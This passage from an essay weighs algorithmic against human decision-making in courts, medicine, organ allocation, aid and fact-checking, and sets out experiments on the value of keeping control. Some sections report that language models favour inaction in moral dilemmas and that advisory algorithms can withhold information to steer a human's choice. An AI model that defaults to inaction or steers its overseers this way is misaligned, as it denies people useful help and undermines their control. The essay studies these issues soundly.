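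Choosing what an algorithm should predict can also involve a value judgement. In *Science* in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues described software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs well, but cost was the wrong stand-in for illness. Black patients had lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they had less access to care, so the software ranked them lower. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

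Tools that predict crime have a similar weakness, because they usually learn from arrests. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* cites evidence that the gap between arrests and actual offending is not random. If the police patrol one district more heavily, its residents will look more dangerous than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

When a child welfare agency decides whether to remove a child, it has to weigh the danger at home against the harm of separation and the parents' claim to raise their own child. A model that predicts future removals learns how earlier staff struck that balance, and its users may mistake its predictions for forecasts of danger.

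### Do people apply their own values consistently?

One argument for carrying the evidence over is that judges differ widely. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that the most lenient fifth of New York City's bail judges released nearly 25 percentage points more defendants than the strictest fifth, although the court assigned cases at random. In a 1981 study of sentencing, 208 federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and agreed unanimously on a prison term in only three. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein attribute about half of the variance between judges in this study to some being harsher overall, and the other half to judges responding differently to particular cases.

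Judges can differ without any of them being inconsistent, since a harsh judge and a lenient one may each have a settled view of what crimes deserve. The differences may also have nothing to do with values. In the Virginia data reported in *Judging Risk*, 42 percent of the low-risk offenders eligible for an alternative to prison received one, and the rate varied very widely between judges. Most judges in the accompanying survey agreed that the risk of reoffending should count, but most also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. Some of them may therefore have sent low-risk people to prison because there was nowhere else to send them.

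Better evidence of inconsistency comes from influences that no theory of punishment could justify. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6 percent longer after the state university's football team lost a game it was expected to win, and the effect was larger for judges who had studied at that university. They also cite a 2019 estimate that a 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7 percent less likely to rule for the applicant, but Holger Spamann later traced that estimate to coding and data errors and found no such effect in a larger sample.

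*Judicial analytics and the great transformation of American Law*, which draws on half a million asylum decisions by 441 judges, argues that if irrelevant facts influence a judge more than the facts of the case do, she probably had weak preferences about the case. A formula would then override little that she cared about.

A formula fitted to a judge's past sentences would give each factor her usual weight every time, as Goldberg's models of clinicians did. But it would miss some good reasons that she responds to, such as real remorse. Her own sentences, meanwhile, vary when she decides the same case on different days. The formula comes closer to her considered view than her own sentences do if the variance due to the reasons it misses is smaller than this day-to-day variance.

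Researchers could estimate both the judge's noise (*n*) and what the formula misses (*m*) without knowing the right sentence for anyone, by giving her the same files twice, some months apart. Suppose the differences between her two sentences have a standard deviation of 8 months. Each difference includes the noise in two sentences, so *n* = 8² / 2 = 32. Suppose also that the gaps between her sentences and the formula's have a standard deviation of 10 months. Those gaps include both her noise and what the formula misses, so *m* = 10² − 32 = 68. Measured against her own considered view, her typical error is then about 6 months and the formula's is about 8. If she decided every file twice and took the average, her error would fall to 4 months.

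The test counts whatever a judge does consistently as part of her values, so a consistent prejudice against one group would count too. It also gives no reason to prefer a harsh judge's weights to a lenient one's. Evidence that judges are inconsistent supports applying weights mechanically, but only after someone has chosen them.

### Is choosing the weights the whole decision?

Opponents reply that a judge has no settled weights for a formula to apply. She works out how much remorse should count against deterrence only when she faces a particular defendant, so using a formula to weigh them takes the decision away from her.

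Nobody has measured how often judges choose wrongly between retribution and mercy, so findings about bail or hiring give no reason to expect a machine to choose better. This argument is weaker as a defence of case-by-case discretion, because if each judge decides for herself how to weigh the two, a defendant's sentence depends on who hears the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan quote a judge who found this "obviously repugnant to one's sense of justice". They add that sentencing guidelines, introduced in the US in the 1970s partly to reduce such differences, may only have moved the discretion to prosecutors, who choose the charges and negotiate the pleas.

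The argument also depends on whose values are involved. A patient choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one may learn what she wants only by choosing, and nobody else can find that out for her. A judge, however, acts for the public, which has an interest in knowing in advance how much weight each aim will get.

### Splitting the facts from the weights

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond proposed a way to divide such decisions. In 1976 he and Leonard Adelman described in *Science* how they had used it in Denver, where the police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets and critics objected that these caused worse injuries. Both sides had been arguing about which bullet to buy. Hammond and Adelman instead asked officials and residents how much they cared about stopping an attacker, limiting the injury to the person shot and protecting bystanders. Separately, experts rated about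 80 bullets on each of the three, without recommending any. The researchers then combined the two sets of answers:

score = *w*₁ × stopping power + *w*₂ × limited injury + *w*₃ × safety of bystanders

With equal weights, the formula picked a hollow-point bullet that stopped attackers better than the police's current one and was less likely to cause severe injury. The city council accepted this bullet. The method suited this dispute because a short list covered everyone's concerns and the experts could rate every option.

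The studies of prediction apply directly to the experts' part of the work, which in sentencing includes forecasting whether a defendant will reoffend. In the late 1970s, a researcher asked judges in Essex County, New Jersey, how likely 960 defendants were to reoffend. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the judges' answers correlated only about 0.2 with what the defendants did over the next 20 years. Better forecasts would help those judges whatever their views on punishment.

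Dividing the work cleanly is harder than the Denver case suggests. *Judging facts, judging norms* compares people who report whether an item has the features a rule prohibits with people who say whether it breaks the rule. The first group in effect finds more violations, because the second group forgives some items that fit the rule's wording. A system trained on the first group's answers would then be stricter than the people whose rule it applies.

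A forecast can also change how much weight a person gives to different considerations. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes an experiment in which judges read invented cases, some with an estimate of the defendant's risk. The estimate lowered the probability of incarceration for affluent defendants from 59.5 to 44.4 percent and raised it for poor ones from 45.8 to 61.2 percent. Perhaps the judges treated poverty as a partial excuse when they were thinking about blame, but as a warning sign when the estimate made them think about risk.

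People keep authority over how to weigh values only if they can trust whoever selects the facts, because control over the facts can become control over the decision. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) points out that research on complementarity usually assumes that the person and the algorithm have the same objective. If they do not, an algorithm that learns how a loan manager responds to advice can choose its recommendations to steer her towards the bank's objective, even though she keeps the final say. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows in a theoretical model that the advisory algorithm that best serves its designer's aims may withhold some of its information from a person with different aims.

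### Who gets a liver

In American liver transplantation, people chose the aim and used a formula to apply it. Before 2002, patients were grouped into a few broad categories of urgency, and within each category those who had waited longest came first. Freeman, Wiesner and colleagues (2004), in *Results of the first year of the new liver allocation plan*, note that earlier studies had found no correlation between waiting time and risk of death. Even older rules ranked patients by whether they were at home, in hospital or in intensive care, but a patient's location came to reflect doctors' habits as much as the patient's needs.

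In February 2002 the United Network for Organ Sharing, which runs the national waiting list, put the patients most likely to die soon at the front. For adults it measured urgency with the MELD score:

MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin and INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots, show how badly the liver is failing, and creatinine shows how well the kidneys are working. A patient with a bilirubin of 4, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.5 scores 22. Regional review boards could give extra priority to patients whom the score served badly, mostly those with early liver cancer, so the system was an algorithm with human exceptions. In the first year, 28 percent of transplants went to these exceptions.

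Freeman and colleagues compared that year with the year before. The rate at which patients died or became too ill for a transplant fell by 3.5 percent, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076), while the transplant rate rose by 10.2 percent. Survival soon after a transplant did not change. Doctors also registered 12 percent fewer patients, and did so later in their illness, because early registration no longer improved their place on the waiting list. A list of sicker patients would be expected to have more deaths, so the small fall may understate the benefit.

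Later accounts of the MELD score for allocating livers are more favourable. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Liver allocation system lowers death rates* (2007) describes research that found fewer waiting-list deaths after the change. In Europe, *Experience Since MELD Implementation* reports that one centre's waiting-list mortality fell from 18 to 10 percent in the year after it adopted the score. Under the old American rules, Black patients were 50 percent more likely to die or become too ill for a transplant while waiting, and KFF Health News' *New System Eliminates Racial Disparities in Liver Transplants* credits the score with ending that gap. These are all comparisons over time, so other changes in care may explain part of the improvement.

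Germany adopted the score in 2006, and the results there were much worse. *The Effects of MELD-Based Liver Allocation on Patient Survival* followed a large Berlin hospital whose transplants fell from 139 in 2005 to 68 in 2012 as organs became scarcer. Five-year survival dropped from 79.9 to 60.3 percent. Nationally, the ratio of waiting-list deaths to active patients nearly doubled. The shortage must account for much of this, but giving each liver to the sickest patient also tends to select patients who do less well after the transplant.

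Whether to favour the sickest patient or the one who would gain most is a question of values, and counting waiting-list deaths already favours the sickest. Since 2018 Britain has ranked many patients by expected benefit, calculated as predicted survival over five years with a transplant minus predicted survival without one. The five-year limit is also a value choice, because a young patient who would gain 30 years gets no more credit than an older one who would gain five.

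The American formula also had a flaw. Women tend to have less muscle than men, so their creatinine is lower when their kidneys are equally weak. If the patient who scored 22 were a woman whose creatinine was 1.1 for this reason, she would score 19 and wait behind men who were no sicker. A revised version, in use since 2023, adds 1.3 points for women, and UNOS (2025) tracks the results by sex. Researchers could find this flaw because the formula was public. An equivalent bias in the unrecorded judgement of hundreds of doctors would have been much harder to find.

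These results are less direct evidence for formulas than Meehl's comparisons are, because the old system also ran on rules. But they show that a public body can choose an aim openly, have a formula apply it, and change the formula when it fails.

### Learning the weights for humanitarian aid

*AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) proposes using people's judgements to estimate the weights given to ethical criteria when allocating aid. It responds to a shortage, as official aid from rich countries fell by 23.1 percent in 2025. In the accompanying online study, participants face 27 dilemmas in which the budget never covers everyone. A model infers the weight they give to each of seven criteria, scores households on those criteria and queues them for a human reviewer. The model is not allowed to reject anyone.

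Nowak avoids fitting a single set of weights because averaging can misrepresent what people want. Suppose 55 of 100 participants rank three uses of the money A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. When a population contains hidden groups like these, the usual way of learning from paired choices amounts to a Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second. B wins by 145 points to 110. Without C on the list, A would win, because 55 of the 100 prefer it to B. AllotNet learns eight sets of weights and mixes them according to who is answering. This keeps the disagreement visible, but a person must still choose which weights to use for real households.

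Real preferences have no known correct answers to test against, Nowak says, so the paper tests the model on a simulated population whose weights are known. The model passed all 16 checks, which shows that the method can recover people's weights if they choose as the simulated people do. Nowak had not yet trained it on real data, and only 12 people, all internal testers, had tried the study. The names of the seven criteria will stay secret until August 2030 to avoid influencing participants, so outsiders cannot assess until then whether they are the right criteria.

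The queue involves another value judgement, because the software ranks aid packages by how much need they meet per dollar. A package that meets 6 units of need for $200 comes ahead of one that meets 10 units for $500, even if the second household is worse off. Nowak warns against "cold cost-effectiveness" elsewhere in the paper, but this ranking reintroduces some of it. When the money runs out, the households at the bottom get nothing unless a reviewer moves them up, so the promise that the machine rejects nobody depends on how carefully the reviewer reads the queue.

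### Language models as judges and moral advisers

Language models will produce an opinion on almost any case, including how much weight each consideration should get. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's ruling was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Whether the model or the judges decided better depends on whether courts should apply the law strictly or temper it with sympathy, which the experiment cannot settle.

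In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a dispute over which state's law applied to a case. GPT-5 chose the legally correct outcome every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for federal judges. This result is closer to the evidence on prediction, because the researchers could score the model and the judges against a correct answer. It is evidence that a model can reliably apply a given rule, but it doesn't show whether a model can choose a good one.

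Other tests ask people to rate a model's moral advice. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Danica Dillion and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an advice column for *The New York Times*. Participants rated the model's answers as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Such ratings matter for whether people will take the advice. But people could rate a bad recommendation highly because its tone is fluent and careful, and the raters were no better able than anyone else to know the right answer.

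Agreement with people is a similarly limited test of whether a model makes good decisions about values. A model that gives the most common answer has predicted public opinion, an ordinary forecasting task that Meehl's evidence suggests machines would do well. But majorities have been wrong about moral questions. And when people are split 70 to 30, no single answer can agree with more than 70 percent of them.

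Researchers can test whether advice is consistent without knowing the right answer. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger omission bias than people, meaning they favoured doing nothing more often. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

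Frequent inaction is not necessarily a bias, since doing nothing may be right in many cases. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore presents each dilemma twice, with the default reversed the second time, as in this example about an injured deer.

| Have the deer put down? (Otherwise nobody will) | Stop someone putting it down? (Otherwise they will) | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Consistently for euthanasia |
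| No | Yes | Consistently against euthanasia |
| No | No | Omission bias |
| Yes | Yes | Action bias |

A model can pass the test with either view of euthanasia, but the test is not neutral on whether killing is worse than letting die. Many philosophers think killing is worse, and someone who holds a strong version of that view could answer "no" both times on principle and fail.

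## What is it worth to people to decide for themselves, and who pays?

Even if a machine applied a person's values perfectly, she might still want to make the decision herself. Economists have measured this intrinsic value of decision rights mostly in laboratories, by seeing how much money people give up to stay in charge.

### Putting a price on control

A manager who refuses to delegate may enjoy deciding, but she may also distrust her deputy or dislike risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate these motives. Two strangers play a game in which one, the principal, has the right to run a project and can hand that right to the other, the agent.

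1. Each player privately picks one of two versions of the project and an effort level of up to 100. The effort is the percentage chance that the project will succeed, and more effort costs more. In most rounds, one version pays the principal better and the other pays the agent better.
2. The principal also names the lowest effort at which she would let the agent take over. If the agent's effort is at least that high, the agent runs the project and pays for the effort. Otherwise the principal does.
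3. After ten rounds, the experimenters turn the principal's answers into pairs of lotteries. The control lottery has the payoffs and chances she would face if she kept the project. The delegation lottery has those she would face with an agent who only just met her minimum.
4. Without telling her where the lotteries come from, they ask for the smallest sure payment she would accept instead of each one. The intrinsic value is her price for the delegation lottery minus her price for the control lottery.

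The principal does best by setting her minimum where she would be equally happy to keep the project or hand it over. A higher minimum excludes agents she would rather have, and a lower one admits agents who leave her worse off. The lotteries from keeping the project and handing it over should then be worth the same to her, unless control has a value of its own. Her attitude to risk and her concern for the other player affect how much she values both lotteries, but her guess about the agent's effort makes no difference.

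In one round, a successful project pays the principal 220 points in her own version and 190 in the agent's, and a failed one pays 100. Her best effort is 60, which costs 36 points and leaves her with 136 on average. She would also earn 136 on average from an agent who makes an effort of 40 and picks his own version, so if she cared only about average earnings, she would set the minimum effort she requires from the agent at 40. If she sets it at 65, she turns down agents who would earn her up to about 158 points, and so gives up as much as 22 points, or about 16 percent of what she earns by keeping control.

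Bartling and colleagues found that principals priced the delegation lotteries 16.7 percent higher than the control lotteries on average, and most principals put a positive value on control. That value rose with the stakes. It was also higher when the two players' interests were closer, which is when it matters least which version is chosen.

Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found a premium of 17.0 percent for individuals. They also tested 30 teams of two, who had to agree on every answer, and found a premium of 17.6 percent. The premium was 8.6 percent in the 21 teams where neither member reported feeling excluded or giving up, and 38.7 percent in the other nine. Teams with poor relations may be less willing to give up control, but the groups are small, and Buffat and colleagues (2023) described this part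 of the analysis as exploratory in the journal version.

### Preference or mistake?

People may also keep control because they overrate themselves. Owens, Grossman and Fackler separated overconfidence from a taste for control in *The Control Premium* (2012 working paper, published 2014). Participants previewed quiz questions and estimated the chance that they, or a partner, would answer each one correctly. Then, with those estimates on the screen, they chose whether to bet on themselves to get one question right or on their partner to get another right. Either bet paid $20 if it won. A participant who gave herself a 50 percent chance and her partner 55 percent, yet bet on herself, knowingly gave up $1 in expected winnings.

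People with accurate beliefs who wanted only to maximise their winnings would have bet on themselves half the time, but participants did so 59.9 percent of the time. Overconfidence explained about two thirds of the excess, and Owens and colleagues attribute the rest to the control premium. On average, participants gave up between $0.62 and $1.19 a choice, or 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings. In the published version, according to the entry *control premium* on a behavioural economics website, they bet on themselves 65 percent of the time, but would have done so 56 percent of the time if they had followed their own estimates.

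The premium varied widely between people. The most common premium was zero, a little over a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some paid to avoid control. The true premium may be higher, since people could have been embarrassed to contradict the estimates on the screen. Participants in another group, who did not see the estimates, bet on themselves significantly more often.

People will even pay for authority that cannot help them. Sloof and von Siemens (2017) sold participants the right to make a decision they knew nothing about. Participants paid more if they believed that choosing for themselves would raise their chance of getting the outcome they wanted. This belief, which psychologists call the illusion of control, was false because an uninformed choice is equally good whoever makes it.

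The distinction matters for policy. A person who loses money because she enjoys deciding has bought something she wants, but if she loses it because she thinks her choice improves her luck, she has made an error that better information could correct. A price that includes both motives overstates how much control is worth.

In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) found pairs of lotteries that each participant liked equally, so choosing between them brought no material advantage. She then asked how much participants would pay to pick one themselves instead of leaving the choice to chance or another person. On average, people paid to choose, and they paid more when the stakes and the risk were higher. Their main motive was a wish for self-determination. They also paid to keep other people from interfering, but only when the lotteries involved losses.

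### A machine as the rival

Most of these experiments pair one person with another. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, added a computer program to Bartling's game in France and Japan. Some principals faced a human agent, some faced only the program, and some faced the program acting on behalf of a passive human who received the money. Comparing the three groups let the researchers estimate what people were paying for, because a principal who faces only a program cannot be seeking power over anyone or freedom from another person's will.

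People paid to keep control in all three groups. When the alternative was the program alone, the average premium was 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. The desire to carry out one's own decision was the only motive with a significant positive effect; the others were having power over someone else's earnings and escaping another person's influence.

This suggests that the premium would remain if a machine replaced the human rival. But the program chose its effort at random, so the experiment does not show what people would pay to keep a decision from a better algorithm. The forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues come closer to measuring this. In one, a person who bet on her own forecasts instead of the statistical model's could expect to lose about 40 cents. That loss reflects both a wish to decide and mistaken confidence, which Owens and colleagues separated. *Don't patronize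 me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* attributes some of the reluctance to use algorithms to a preference for authorship, since people are more willing to use a better algorithm if they can influence its forecast a little.

### From 90 cents to a hospital

In the French sessions, 100 points were worth €2.50, so the average premium against the program was about 90 cents. Bartling and colleagues argue that their result matters outside the laboratory because the premium rose with the stakes. But their high stakes were only double their low stakes, which is a weak basis for predicting what people would do when their health or liberty is at risk.

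If the 17 percent carried over to medicine, the average patient would value about 8.6 years of life under a treatment she chose herself as much as 10 years under one somebody else chose. Surveys of patients give little support for that. In a Canadian study from 1992, Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan found that 64 percent of the public would want to choose their own treatment if they had cancer, but 59 percent of people who had just been diagnosed with cancer wanted their doctors to choose. Attitudes may have changed since then, but the gap is a reason to distrust healthy people's predictions about decisions they have never faced.

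Doctors and judges can also be blamed for their decisions. Owens and colleagues cite experiments in which people hand over harmful decisions to shift responsibility, and Albright offered a similar explanation for why Kentucky judges became more lenient once the legislature recommended leniency. A judge may therefore want less authority over a hard case than experiments on the value of deciding for oneself suggest.

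The experiments show that many people will pay to decide for themselves, even when the alternative is a machine and they gain nothing by deciding. They don't provide a usable estimate of what deciding is worth to people in a diagnosis or a bail hearing. They also measure what the decider gives up, whereas in a courtroom someone else bears most of the loss.

### Whose agency?

Writers on AI often say that human-decision rules preserve human agency, but the word covers several things that different people hold.

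| Kind of agency | Example | Who decides | Who bears the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional authority over others | A judge sets bail | The judge | Defendants and victims of crime |
| Control of one's own affairs | A patient refuses surgery | The patient | Mostly the patient |
| Collective control of institutions | A public body changes how it allocates livers | The public, through its representatives | The public, unevenly |

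Bartling and colleagues cite evidence that scientists and the self-employed accept lower earnings in return for autonomy, so a hospital that took the final decision away from its radiologists might have to pay them more. If a radiologist who reads 10,000 images a year would accept $10,000 less in annual pay to keep the final decision, that authority is worth $1 an image to her. In the invented screening programme, it costs about $40 an image.

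Even a much larger sum would not settle the matter, because patients did not agree to bear the errors in exchange for a doctor's satisfaction. Economists usually count everybody's preferences, including a doctor's, but that principle would also count the pleasure of dominating people. Bartling and colleagues quote Adam Smith's prediction that a democracy of slave holders would never abolish slavery because of their "love of domination". Most defenders of medical authority argue instead that it serves patients, and researchers can test that claim by comparing results.

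A patient's control of her own treatment is different because she bears the consequences of her own mistakes. An adult may refuse chemotherapy that would probably extend her life, and a doctor who overrules her wrongs her even if the doctor is right about the odds. The limit is harm to others. Swedish doctors, for example, may have added to drug resistance by departing from antibiotic guidelines for their own families.

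A rule that a doctor must make the final decision does little for this kind of agency, because it moves the decision from the machine to the doctor and gives the patient no more control. If she trusts the algorithm more than the doctor, the rule may even stop her from getting what she wants.

### Is deciding good in itself?

Philosophers who think so do not base their case on what people would pay. John Stuart Mill regarded liberty as one of the elements of well-being. Martha Nussbaum argues that the central human capabilities, which include planning one's own life, are valuable in themselves as well as useful for getting other things. On this view, if a perfect adviser ran a person's affairs without asking her, she would get good results but still lack part of a good life.

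The variation between participants is one reason for doubt. If the most common control premium is zero, many people do not seem to feel the loss of control. A defender can reply that what people would pay for something can differ from its value, since a prisoner used to his cell would pay little to leave it, but his freedom still matters.

A harder objection is that delegating can itself be a way to exercise control. Someone who tells her bank to invest her savings automatically has decided how to run her affairs, and may have more time for the decisions she cares about. She needs the power to choose the arrangement and to leave it. Requiring her to make every investment herself would reduce her freedom. The argument therefore supports letting people decide for themselves, but not forcing them to, and it does not extend to deciding for others.

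### Is anyone owed a human decision?

A defendant does not make the decision at his bail hearing, so anyone who defends human judgement for his sake has to argue that he is owed it. The usual argument is that a judge can listen to him, understand what a month in jail would mean to him and answer for her decision afterwards, whereas a formula treats him as a set of facts and cannot be held responsible.

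In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American legal scholar Aziz Huq doubted that this idea justifies a general right to a human decision. He considered people's interest in accuracy, in taking part and in receiving reasons, as well as wider effects on society, and found that human decisions often serve these interests badly and that a machine can sometimes serve them just as well. He suggested that people might be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one that is accurate and respects due process, privacy and equality.

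The evidence from bail courts supports part of his case. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided before the brief hearing began, so defendants had little chance to be heard. Unrelated violent cases also swayed some judges, though none of them would have given a defendant that reason. When an official signs whatever the software produces, the person affected doesn't really get a human decision.

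One weakness of Huq's alternative is that calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together and gives an individual defendant no one to argue with. A defendant can ask a judge why she jailed him, voters can remove her, and a higher court can reverse her decision. Research on procedural justice, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, has found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the process was fair and they had a say. A human judge may be valuable for hearing the defendant's side even if she is worse at forecasting what he will do.

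If the right to a human decision belongs to the defendant, he should also be able to give it up. A man whom the algorithm rates low-risk might gladly accept its recommendation. But courts could not infer the value of a human decision from such choices alone, because people with poor scores would choose the judge in the hope of a better result. An experimenter would have to hold the chance of release constant, as Bartling and colleagues did with their lotteries.

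### Many small delegations

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues make the collective argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats its people risks strikes and refusals to cooperate. If AI systems take over this work, people lose that leverage, even if no single decision goes wrong, no law changes and no system rebels.

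Replacing a person with a machine may make sense in each case, because the machine is cheaper or more accurate, and competition puts pressure on any company or country that holds back. People's losses of influence also reinforce one another. For example, a company that no longer depends on workers can use its wealth to influence legislation, while citizens whom the state no longer needs have less power to resist. By the time the overall effect is clear, people may be unable to reverse it.

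Studies of accuracy would miss such a loss. If an algorithm makes 35 fewer errors per 1,000 hearings, the study records only that gain. The omission matters most where the state uses force. A court that needs hundreds of judges to jail people is harder to turn against political opponents than one that runs on a formula controlled by a few officials, because some judges may refuse. Their willingness to refuse would be extremely valuable in a rare emergency but would add almost nothing to their average accuracy in ordinary years.

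There are good objections to this argument. People have leverage when they are needed and can refuse, so a rule that only requires their signature may preserve none of it. Delegating can also increase collective control, as when the American liver score replaced doctors' varying habits with a public formula that critics could examine and correct. The argument is strongest for the economy and the state as a whole, and it is hard to say how much one hospital's use of an X-ray reader contributes. Nobody has measured the effect, so people could invoke it against any automation.

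Supporters can answer that governments have often regulated harms that are tiny individually, such as the exhaust from one car. But regulators can measure pollution and compare its sources. To use the collective argument well, lawmakers would need to identify which delegations to algorithms remove real leverage. Those in courts and policing are more likely to do so than those in mammography.

### The break-even value

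Nobody can state the exact worth of a human decision, but it is possible to calculate how much it would have to be worth:

break-even value = cost of the rule ÷ number of cases it covers

A rule is justified if the agency it preserves is worth more than the break-even value in the average case. If the algorithm is worse than the person, as in Dane County, the break-even value is negative and the rule is justified even if agency is worth nothing. If people expect the algorithm to improve, they will have to defend a higher value for agency.

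In the invented screening programme, requiring a human reader breaks even if patients value one at about $40 on average. Patients can judge the trade-off more easily as a risk. Each person who insists on a human reader accepts an extra chance of about 1 in 2,000 that the programme will miss an illness and about 1 in 100 of a needless recall, and the programme pays $10 for the reading. Some people might accept that. If only a fifth of patients care who reads the image, they must value a human reader at $200 on average to justify the rule for everybody.

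In the bail estimates from the mid-Atlantic city, the judges' gap of 2.4 percentage points means one extra missed court date or new arrest for about every 42 people released. Someone who defends the judges' authority on grounds of dignity has to think that 42 human decisions are worth that. The harm also doesn't fall only on the public, because harmless defendants sit in jail in place of the extra offenders whom judges release.

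Sometimes the break-even value is low. The hypothetical rule on driverless cars would cost lives valued at $20 billion a year. Those cars would have done a tenth of American driving, roughly 320 billion miles, so the cost is about 6 cents a mile, excluding injuries. Many people who enjoy driving would pay that to keep doing it. But some of the people killed would be pedestrians or people in other cars, who get none of the enjoyment. And if the rule requires an operator in a robotaxi, the passenger bears part of the cost without getting to drive.

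The collective benefit of human decisions has to be weighed against their total cost. If rules requiring human decisions covered a billion decisions a year in a country of 300 million people, at $40 each, the total would be $40 billion a year, or about $133 a person. Citizens might consider that a reasonable price for keeping institutions under human control, much as they pay for elections and an army. But they would want to know that the money bought control, and spending the same amount on every decision is unlikely to be the best way to buy it. If most of the protection comes from the judges, police officers and soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order, it could be worth paying far more than $40 for each of their decisions, while having a human read a routine X-ray might protect nothing.

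## Which rules keep people in charge at a lower cost?

Requiring a person to make every decision means accepting extra errors on routine X-rays just as on arrests that an officer might refuse to carry out. Other rules avoid some of these errors by reserving only some decisions for people, or by giving people a part in every decision but not the final say. These rules differ in how many extra errors they avoid, what they leave for people to decide, and which people decide it.

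### Splitting the cases

An institution can let an algorithm decide the cases it is sure about and send the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out where to draw the line for fact-checking. Suppose an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true. Someone who accepts its verdict will be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements that people get right when they can see *x*. The AI should decide alone wherever

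max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

To measure *V*, the researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each and showed them the probability that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave of each being true. The participants could search the web, but GPT-4o could not. When GPT-4o gave a 57 percent chance that a statement was true, people were right about 64 percent of the time, which was better than the AI alone. When it gave 81 percent, they were right about 79 percent of the time and would have done slightly better if they had agreed with it. The AI did better alone when its probability was below 33 percent or above 69 percent.

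The researchers then tested the arrangements on new participants, except for the AI alone, whose accuracy they could calculate.

| Who decides | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's forecast | 68.9% |
| People with the forecast | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without the forecast | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with the forecast | 74.9% |

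In this experiment, reserving every decision to people added 26 errors per 1,000 statements, even when they saw the forecast. Splitting the cases between people and the algorithm also cut people's time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. On the uncertain cases, the forecast made no detectable difference. The chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues also favoured splitting the cases.

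The split depends on the system's probabilities being accurate. The researchers corrected GPT-4o's probabilities using about 42,000 statements with known answers, and a court or hospital may have far fewer. People also don't review the cases the system is confident about, so if a data feed broke, as one did in Allegheny County, the system could go on making wrong decisions without anyone seeing them. Sending staff a random sample of the automated cases would expose such a fault at a modest cost.

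People have real authority over the cases they receive, but they receive fewer as the software improves. In a later version of the paper, the researchers estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best split gave people a much smaller but still substantial share of the statements, and was barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### Requiring two people to overrule the machine

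Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond AI advice* that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without seeing the AI's answer. In a yes-or-no decision, the AI's answer therefore stands unless two people independently reach the opposite one.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and its answer is reversed only when two people both reject it. If each person is right 80 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both wrongly reject 36 of the AI's correct answers (0.2 × 0.2 × 900) and both rightly reject 64 of its wrong ones (0.8 × 0.8 × 100), so accuracy rises to 92.8 percent. If each person is right only 70 percent of the time, they will wrongly reject 81 and rightly reject 49, and accuracy falls to 86.8 percent. With this AI, each person must be right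 more than 75 percent of the time for the rule to improve accuracy.

Berger and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. It did better than people advised by AI on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although on four the plausible range included no gain. The gain was 4.45 points when pooled and 5.8 points on rearrest. The method did not always beat the AI alone, but where advised people did worse than the AI, it narrowed the gap.

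The gain came from cases where the AI and the first person disagreed. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Advised people accepted the correction in 34 percent of these cases, while the tie-breaker sided with the AI in 71 percent. In another 13 of every 100, the AI was wrong and the first person was right. Advised people kept their correct answer in 80 percent of these cases, but the tie-breaker agreed with the first person in only 47 percent, probably because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. The tie-breaker method was therefore worse at catching the AI's mistakes, but it did better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

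The method also needs more staff than advice does, since 20 to 49 percent of cases went to a second person. The researchers only simulated it, by combining judgements people had already recorded. In live use, a tie-breaker would know that every case reaching her was a dispute, and a first reader might take less care if she knew that someone could correct her.

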